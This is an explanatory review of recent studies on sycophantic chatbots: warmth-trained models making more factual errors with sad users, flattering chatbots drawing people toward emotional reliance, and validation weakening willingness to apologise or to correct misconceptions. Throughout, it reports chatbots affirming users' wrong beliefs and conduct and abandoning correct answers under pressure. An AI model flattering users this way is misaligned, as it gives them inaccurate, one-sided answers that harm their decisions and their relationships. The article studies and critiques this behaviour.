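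The researchers asked the original models and the versions trained to be warmer the same questions on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points.

The team then expanded each question with a sentence about the user's feelings, her relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In some versions, the user also stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original ones.

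| What the user's message included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. Sadness widened the gap by 60%, the largest effect of any single addition, so the models were least reliable, compared with their original versions, when users expressed sadness. Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness did not change the gap significantly.

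Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The warm models' shorter replies explained only a small part of their additional errors. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. A company that relied on such tests could therefore release a warmer model without noticing that it had become less accurate.

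The study measured the models' answers but not whether people followed them. The puzzle experiments allow a rough estimate. If people adopted wrong answers 80% of the time, as Shaw and Nave's participants did, 12 more errors in every 100 answers to sad users would leave nine or ten more people with a wrong answer. The true number could be quite different, because the studies used different models and questions, and nobody has measured whether sad people check answers less carefully.

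All of the test questions had correct answers, so the study can't show whether warmth also worsens advice about a quarrel or a career. But people often mix factual questions with personal ones. A woman may tell a chatbot that she has been miserable since she quarrelled with her sister, and ask in the same message whether she can safely take a sleeping pill with her other medicine. The warmth she hopes for could make the answer about the pill less reliable, and she would have no easy way to tell.

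## Does a flattering chatbot draw people to it for emotional support?

A chatbot that affirms people's views draws them towards it for personal advice, but the effect over three weeks is small. The best evidence comes from five experiments that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues published in May 2026, with 3,075 adults in the United States and 12,766 conversations. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their main predictions and analyses before collecting the data. People seemed to like the flattering chatbot because they felt it understood them, not because they thought its advice was more useful.

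All the chatbots in these experiments were GPT-4o with different hidden instructions. The sycophantic version affirmed the user. GPT-4o tends to do this anyway, so for the neutral version the researchers had the model write a reply, then removed any validating language in a second step. This editing may also make replies sound colder, so part of the difference between the two versions may come from warmth rather than agreement.

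### The support people want and the support they get

In the first study, participants wanted understanding and care (*emotional* support) and recognition of their strengths (*esteem* support) mainly from people close to them. The study also covered practical advice (*informational* support) and help feeling surer about the situation (*certainty* support). Each participant rated either a person or a chatbot, so no one compared the two directly.

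In the second study, 391 people each described a personal situation and discussed it with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, assigned at random. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot gave higher ratings for both emotional and esteem support. A flattering chatbot therefore provides more of the kinds of support that people mainly want from one another. But nobody in either study rated a real conversation with a friend, so the results don't show that the chatbot provides as much support as a friend would.

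In the third study, 592 participants each named the person they would normally go to for advice, then discussed their situation with one of the two chatbots. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand them. For example, after a chatbot has agreed with everything a woman said about the quarrel with her sister, she may find it harder to call a friend who will ask about her own part in it.

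The effect was no weaker among people who were very close to the person they had named. However, the researchers measured only what people expected, and nobody had to make the call. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so flattery may have made that person seem harder to talk to, or the neutral chatbot may have helped people work out how to explain themselves.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

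In the fourth study, a three-week trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had four conversations a week of at least seven turns each. Every week they also answered questions about whether they would rather take personal problems to their chatbot or to people close to them.

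By the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Flattery narrowed the gap between the two (d = 0.19). If the four groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.04 to 0.34, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

Even 0.19 may make the difference look slightly bigger than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated it by dividing the difference by the spread of people's averages over the three weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so dividing by the spread of single answers would have given a smaller number.

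The trial can't show how much any one participant changed, because the researchers first asked about AI chatbots in general and afterwards about the participant's own chatbot. The randomly assigned groups can still be compared, and the conclusion was the same when the researchers took the starting answers into account.

People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). This result needs more caution than the one on advice because satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the four main outcomes. Testing ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 40% chance of at least one. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so there is no baseline for the weekly measures, and the neutral chatbot may have made people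 more satisfied rather than the sycophantic one making them less so.

Flattery did not change how much time people spent with others. This is somewhat reassuring about displacement, one of the main signs of emotional dependence, though three weeks is a short time to lose touch with friends. Time spent together also doesn't measure what people talk about, so it would miss someone who sees his partner as often as before but takes his complaints to a chatbot. The Next Web (2026) describes a writer in Texas who discovered that her boyfriend had been venting to ChatGPT about their relationship.

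Other results suggest the sycophantic chatbot's pull was modest. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between people with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots. About 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, and dropout rates did not differ clearly between the three chatbots. If people had been strongly attached to the sycophantic chatbot, more of them might have stayed to the end. But everyone who finished earned a $10 bonus, which gave people a reason to continue even with a chatbot they disliked.

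PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes shorter experiments in which people discussed gun control and other political issues with chatbots that validated or questioned their views. Flattery raised people's opinions of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such rise in their trial after three weeks of personal advice. The effect may fade soon after a conversation, or it may depend on the topic.

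In the trial, the effects of flattery on the main outcomes did not clearly depend on the strength of people's social networks, how agreeable they were, or how much they had trusted AI advice beforehand. But detecting a difference between subgroups takes a much larger sample than detecting an average effect, and the average effect here was only just detectable. The trial could easily have missed a somewhat stronger effect on isolated people.

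The choice of topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in everyday use. Participants picked from 16 prompts about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose these situations because uncritical validation could be harmful and sycophantic replies would differ most from neutral ones. A chatbot has much less opportunity for flattery when a user wants help choosing a birthday present.

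### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues used *mediation analysis* to investigate why the flattering chatbot attracted people. This method splits an effect into the routes it might take. For each route, researchers multiply two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the flattering chatbot changes a feeling, such as feeling understood, and b is how much more drawn to the chatbot people are for each extra point of that feeling, comparing people who used the same version. If flattery raises the sense of being understood by 0.5 points, and each extra point goes with a 0.4-point rise in preference for the chatbot, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If either a or b is zero, flattery doesn't attract people through that feeling.

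The flattering chatbot drew people to it by making them feel understood, and there was no sign that it did so by making them more certain. Going by this result, the woman who quarrelled with her sister would return to the chatbot because it seemed to grasp why she was hurt, not because it left her surer that she was right. That is closer to relying on it for comfort than for decisions, even though every conversation was about a problem that might have called for advice.

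The second number in the formula is weaker evidence than the first, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood people felt. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots may feel more understood and also want to come back, without one causing the other. The researchers also found no sign that the chatbots drew people back by making them more certain, but that doesn't rule it out for some people. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for managing stress, validation and certainty were much the same thing for one participant, who learned nothing new but valued the "validation that there isn't something I'm missing".

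Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that people felt closer to chatbots that replied warmly and with empathy, and that feeling understood and validated tended to drive this closeness. This finding doesn't separate feeling understood from feeling validated, but a chatbot could show understanding without agreeing. It might tell the woman that it can see why her sister's remark hurt, and add that her sister may not have meant it that way. An experiment could compare this chatbot with one that simply agrees with her. If people were equally keen to return to both, a company could comfort people without flattering them.

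### Choosing among three chatbots

In the fifth study, 500 people each described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with each of the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, labelled only as Models A, B and C. The researchers varied which label belonged to which style, then asked participants which chatbot they would most like to continue talking to.

Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, compared with the 33.3% expected if people had no preference. The margin of error runs from about 50% to 59%, so a majority probably preferred it, though not a large one. People were no more likely to choose the model they had tried first.

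People who chose the sycophantic model were much more likely than the others to say their model understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging model to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging model more often said it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say their model gave the most useful advice.

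That last result doesn't mean the advice was equally good. Ibrahim and colleagues examined the advice participants received in the three-week trial and found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. People may find advice useful partly because it suits them.

Each conversation in the fifth study had only three turns, so the choice reflects a first impression. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking chatbot lost much of its extra appeal over time, and a flattering one might too.

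Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them from sycophancy, since so many would pick the sycophantic one. This seems reasonable when the styles aren't explained, as in the study, where participants had to work out each model's style from a few replies. However, the researchers suggest testing whether clear information about style, or warnings about its consequences, would change people's preferences.

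### Do these choices measure validation-seeking?

The questionnaires on emotional dependence don't score validation-seeking separately, but people's preference for a chatbot over close friends is a fairly good substitute for comparing groups in the trial. The sycophantic and neutral chatbots used the same model, and participants were asked to spend the same amount of time with either one. If people were more inclined to take their problems to the sycophantic chatbot, its manner was probably the reason.

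One person's score is much harder to interpret. A woman might prefer a chatbot because it answers at midnight, because she is embarrassed, or because her friends give poor advice. A quarrel with her closest friend would also raise her score, even if her view of the chatbot stayed the same. And because the question is about advice, her answer mixes wanting to hear that she is right with wanting help deciding.

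Some regular users even try to avoid validation. *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments about AI and mental health support, describes people who ask a chatbot to argue both sides, or who object when it is too nice. One replied to a compliment by asking, "Or are you just massaging my ego?" These people might well prefer a chatbot to their friends for some problems, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret that preference as validation-seeking.

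Other possible measures have similar gaps.

| Measure | Who could score high without seeking validation? | Who could seek validation but score low? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring a chatbot to close friends for advice | Someone with nobody to ask at midnight | Someone whose best friend always takes her side |
| Choosing a sycophantic model after trying several | Someone who found it easy to talk to | Someone who wants praise but finds this model insincere |
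| Asking a chatbot "am I wrong?" | Someone who honestly wants a verdict | Someone who tells the story so that only one verdict is possible |
| Asking again until the chatbot agrees | Someone correcting a misunderstanding | Someone whose chatbot agrees at once |

The last measure comes closest to capturing validation-seeking because it records what people do when they don't get agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence from real conversations that users push chatbots to validate them. But this measure would work badly with a very sycophantic model, because people who get agreement immediately have no reason to push for it.

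What people want the chatbot to validate also matters. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) distinguishes informational, cognitive and affective sycophancy, roughly going along with a user's facts, reasoning or feelings. A person may want a chatbot to accept that she is hurt but still want to know whether she has misread her sister's message. A single score for validation-seeking would not capture that difference.

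People can also prefer flattery without recognising it. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy rated flattering and non-flattering chatbots as equally objective. People who think a chatbot is impartial are not deliberately seeking flattery from it. Participants in the fifth study may have noticed the difference more easily because they tried three styles in succession.

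To test whether people deliberately seek validation, researchers could tell them that one chatbot will usually take their side and another will question them, then let them choose. They could also make the agreeable one slightly less convenient, for example by adding a short wait. People who still chose it would have shown that they wanted agreement enough to accept the inconvenience. Repeating the choice with different problems would show whether this was a lasting habit or just the result of a bad week.

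### Do ordinary chatbots already flatter people?

Hall and Hart (2026) compared a validating chatbot, a challenging chatbot, and a popular model with no special instructions. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them, romantic or otherwise, and discussed it with one of the three.

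People who talked to the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Hall and Hart take the longer, more detailed replies as a sign of greater mental effort. Reply length has the advantage of being observed rather than self-reported. But disagreement gives people more to explain, so they may write more to defend their first opinion without reconsidering it. In the stress study, one participant seemed to want this kind of challenge: "Lots of validation. It might have been better if it had challenged me."

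The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and mental effort. But with about 146 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed differences of around 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as the effects in the three-week trial.

This affects how researchers should choose a comparison group. If a company's ordinary chatbot already flatters users, comparing it with a deliberately flattering version measures only the effect of extra flattery. Finding no difference would not show that flattery has no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues removed the affirming language from their neutral chatbot, so their results estimate the effect of flattery itself, although few people use a chatbot without such language.

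How much ordinary chatbots flatter people also depends on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was more than a year old when they began their experiments in January 2026. Because they set the chatbot's manner through instructions, their findings may still apply to newer models that affirm users as much, but the findings can't show how many newer models do.

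The chatbots in the three-week trial also kept no memory of earlier conversations, unlike many current products. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis*, found that giving a model a stored profile of the user made it more sycophantic, so the trial may understate how strongly a product with memory attracts people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that memory could also make people feel understood without any flattery, because they would have less to explain. A chatbot that remembered last month's quarrel might draw the woman back even if it told her she had been unfair to her sister.

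## Does a flattering chatbot distort people's decisions?

Two large studies from 2026 seem to have opposite results. In one, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot felt surer that they had been right and were less willing to make up with the other person. In the other, people who discussed economic decisions with a flattering chatbot moved away from the choices they had been inclined to make. Much of the disagreement arises because the first study compared the flattering chatbot with one that criticised the user, while the second compared it with no chatbot.

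### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, used another model to label the replies, and calculated:

action endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals)

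They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. Human advisers affirmed users' actions 39% of the time. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists rates of 77% to 94% for the models, which average 87%. The models therefore affirmed users' actions more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, also describes the gaps as percentage points, from 38 to 55 depending on the model.

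The rate excludes replies that took no explicit side, because human annotators could not reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. Such replies made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly approved in about 25%, still double the 12% for people. People explicitly disapproved in 19% of their replies, and the models in about 3%.

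Nearly all of the human replies were highly rated comments from Reddit, where advice can be blunter than a friend's. But that probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since AI advisers in the donation experiment also affirmed people's plans far more often than human advisers did.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 Reddit posts about disputes in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. On a third set, of statements about harmful or irresponsible conduct, the models' endorsement rates averaged 47% and ranged from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for a DeepSeek model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular chatbot.

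### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. In one dispute, the person had shared news of a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had just had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong.

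In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions told the model to view the user's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants then rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how the flattering version changed average ratings, on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one.

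| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Neither a warm tone nor the label saying who wrote the reply clearly changed the effects. People trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement about as much either way.

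"Dependence" in the paper's title refers to trust and to how likely people said they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. That likelihood was 13% higher after flattery. Neither is emotional dependence, which a single conversation could hardly produce.

A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. In the live chats, average willingness to repair, calculated from the published figures, was roughly 4.9 after criticism and 4.4 after flattery. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much of that gap came from flattery making people less conciliatory and how much came from criticism making them more so.

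However, the flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the researchers gave them the same conversations without the special instructions. The experiment is therefore closer to comparing an ordinary chatbot with a stern one than its labels suggest.

### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group. They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each, from a set of 30 taken from research on economic choice. Participants decided, for example, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or how large a taxpayer's bill would be. In 24 of the 30 tasks, the decision could affect real payments.

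For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot had instructions designed to imitate an ordinary product. The other had an additional instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

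The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot pushes people with opposite leanings further apart. They measured each choice in standard deviations and calculated:

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

Suppose one woman is leaning towards putting most of her money in a stock fund and another towards keeping most of hers in savings. If a chatbot tells each of them how sensible she is, the first may invest even more and the second even less, widening the gap between their investments.

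| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's considerations that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices among people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices among people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chatbot | −0.22 | −0.03, not significant |

Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth, even though it favoured users' leanings and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

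Most of the experts surveyed had expected a different result. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people apart. They had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and in such tasks a chatbot can narrow the gap just by making people's choices more random. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were, the estimate fell to 0.13. That is still convergence, and randomness can't explain why the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

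For the other tasks, convergence isn't necessarily an improvement. A cautious person and a bold one should probably invest different amounts, and a chatbot that moves both towards the middle may leave each with a less suitable choice. People felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a chatbot raised confidence even when half of its answers were wrong.

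Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including several from 2026. Every model gave more reasons for what the user was leaning toward than against it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

### Do users discount the flattery?

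Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to lean their way and correct for it. A simplified version of their argument goes like this:

what the user infers = the chatbot's honest view + (actual slant − expected slant)

Suppose a chatbot estimates that a job should pay £46,000, but shifts its suggestion by £3,000 towards whatever the user has in mind. It tells a woman who hopes to ask for a lot £49,000, and her more timid brother £43,000. If both allow for a £3,000 slant, both infer £46,000 and their requests move closer together. If the company raises the slant to £5,000, the chatbot tells her £51,000 and him £41,000. If they still allow for only £3,000, she infers £48,000 and he infers £44,000. Their requests may still move closer together, but by less.

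This fits the weaker convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, since regular users have had more practice. But regular users may differ in other ways, such as how well they question a chatbot, so this evidence is indirect.

Other studies cast doubt on the idea that people consciously discount flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study saw the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, and flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford University that users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Someone can know that chatbots flatter people in general and still fail to allow for it in a particular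 conversation.

People could also discount flattery without being able to describe it, as they do with a shop assistant's compliments. Or they may have found the chatbot's facts useful. Convergence was greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more objective facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. These are correlations, but they suggest that a chatbot can flatter people and still give them useful information.

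### Politics and faulty code

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot made them less so. People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

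One-sided information seems to affect people's decisions much more than flattery does. Rathje and colleagues traced sycophantic chatbots' effect on attitudes to the one-sided facts they presented, and people's enjoyment of the chatbots to validation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how far choices converged, followed by agreement and then flattery.

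A smaller experiment, *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people who hold mistaken beliefs about a technical problem. In it, 24 students who were new to machine learning tried to improve two faulty prediction programs, each with four planted errors, such as badly unbalanced data. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, both based on GPT-4.1. When a student suggested a wrong explanation, the highly sycophantic chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it.

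Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and ended up with worse programs when they used the highly sycophantic chatbot than when they used the other one. They relied on the two chatbots about equally, but far more of their reliance on the sycophantic one was overreliance. Yet they rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

The experiment had only 24 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The less sycophantic chatbot also had help correcting students that an ordinary chatbot usually lacks. A separate model that had seen the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them on to both chatbots. Because no student worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no help.

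### What explains the disagreement?

Much of the difference between results comes from the choice of comparison group. The table groups the main results by what the researchers compared with the more flattering chatbot.

| Study | More flattering chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approved of the user's conduct | A disapproving chatbot | People felt more in the right and less willing to make up |
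| Bo and colleagues | Endorsed misconceptions | A chatbot that corrected them | Students kept more misconceptions and did worse |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence in the user's leaning | An ordinary chatbot | Choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence in the user's leaning | No chatbot | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Choices 0.22 standard deviations closer |

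Whenever researchers compared a more flattering chatbot with a less flattering one, the more flattering one kept people closer to their original views. If Conlon and Schwardmann had left out the group without a chatbot, they could have reported that sycophancy drives people apart, and the experts would have been less surprised. The opposite result appears only when chatbot users are compared with people deciding alone, because even slanted advice contains some information.

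A company deciding how agreeable to make its chatbot needs to compare two chatbots, and the studies mostly agree that more flattery is worse. A person deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all needs to compare asking with not asking. Asking would probably help them do slightly better on economic tasks, but neither study shows whether it would help in a quarrel with a sister.

Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they should do, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made choices that could cost them money. People may say they won't apologise and then do so the next morning, so measuring intentions could overstate the harm from flattery. But this is a weak explanation for the disagreement as a whole, because Bo and colleagues measured the students' actual work and still found harm. In the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also had people write a message to the other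 person, which isn't a real apology but takes more effort than ticking a box. After the flattering reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 75% after the critical one.

Whether a decision involves a personal conflict or an economic task probably matters more. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks with a moral side and those without, but their moral tasks involved small sums and strangers. Sending 50 cents to someone you will never meet is very different from admitting to your sister that you were unkind. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery might have stronger effects where people's identities are at stake.

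A chatbot also has much less information about a quarrel than about a tax bill. It can calculate the tax regardless of what the user hopes to hear, but its only account of the quarrel comes from one of the two people in it. The most useful thing it could add is how the other person might see it, which a flattering chatbot tends to leave out. In the earlier version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages. By contrast, 38% of the considerations offered by Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot went against the user's leaning.

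Their data allow a rough estimate of how one-sided a chatbot can become before it makes people's choices diverge. Across tasks, each additional percentage point in the share of considerations supporting the user was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less convergence. At that rate, convergence would disappear once slightly more than 80% of the considerations supported the user, and choices would diverge beyond that. A chatbot that almost never mentions the other side of a quarrel could well be past this point. However, this estimate extrapolates from economic tasks to a very different kind of conversation, so it gives a reason to expect divergence but is not evidence of it.

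If the balance of information is what matters, flattery could also do harm in impersonal tasks where the chatbot controls most of the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with 557 people, using a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason in which people try to discover a hidden rule and tend to look only for examples that fit their first guess. It compared an ordinary chatbot with feedback that confirmed or contradicted people's guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit. Nobody has a personal stake in such a puzzle, so it would be wrong to simply treat personal advice as harmful and economic advice as harmless.

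In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested whether the comparison group matters. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version, an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic ones. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. But their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and only 3.6% with the ordinary one.

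The experiment had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest effects on opinion. The drop in confidence is also less certain when the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested. Still, the results are consistent with ordinary chatbots already not raising most of the doubts that a franker adviser would.

### Do people want a more flattering adviser?

Studies also seem to conflict on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference could be due to chance. But for personal problems, most people in the five-study paper by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or challenging one.

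Both results can be true because the studies started from different levels of flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already had plenty. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with two that flattered people less than they are used to. People may want about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots provide, dislike getting less, and gain nothing from getting more.

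Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective one and two sycophantic ones in a single experiment. On five-point scales, people rated the objective chatbot lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). They also rated it as less respectful, although it was instructed to be respectful. The two sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

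In a separate test, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly push each version of the chatbot towards wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version, which participants liked least, finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Participants never saw this test, so they did not knowingly choose the less accurate adviser.

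Personal conversations may be different, since people might welcome more flattery about a divorce than about a ban on plastics. But in Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems, the ordinary and validating chatbots attracted people about equally, which hints that demand for flattery levels off there too.

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to make their models less sycophantic, because users prefer sycophantic ones. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies to increase sycophancy either. Together, these claims imply that chatbots will stay about as flattering as they are. That depends on why people disliked the objective chatbot, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of its disagreement from that of its tone. If the tone was the problem, a company could make its chatbot more candid without losing users by having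 it disagree more kindly.
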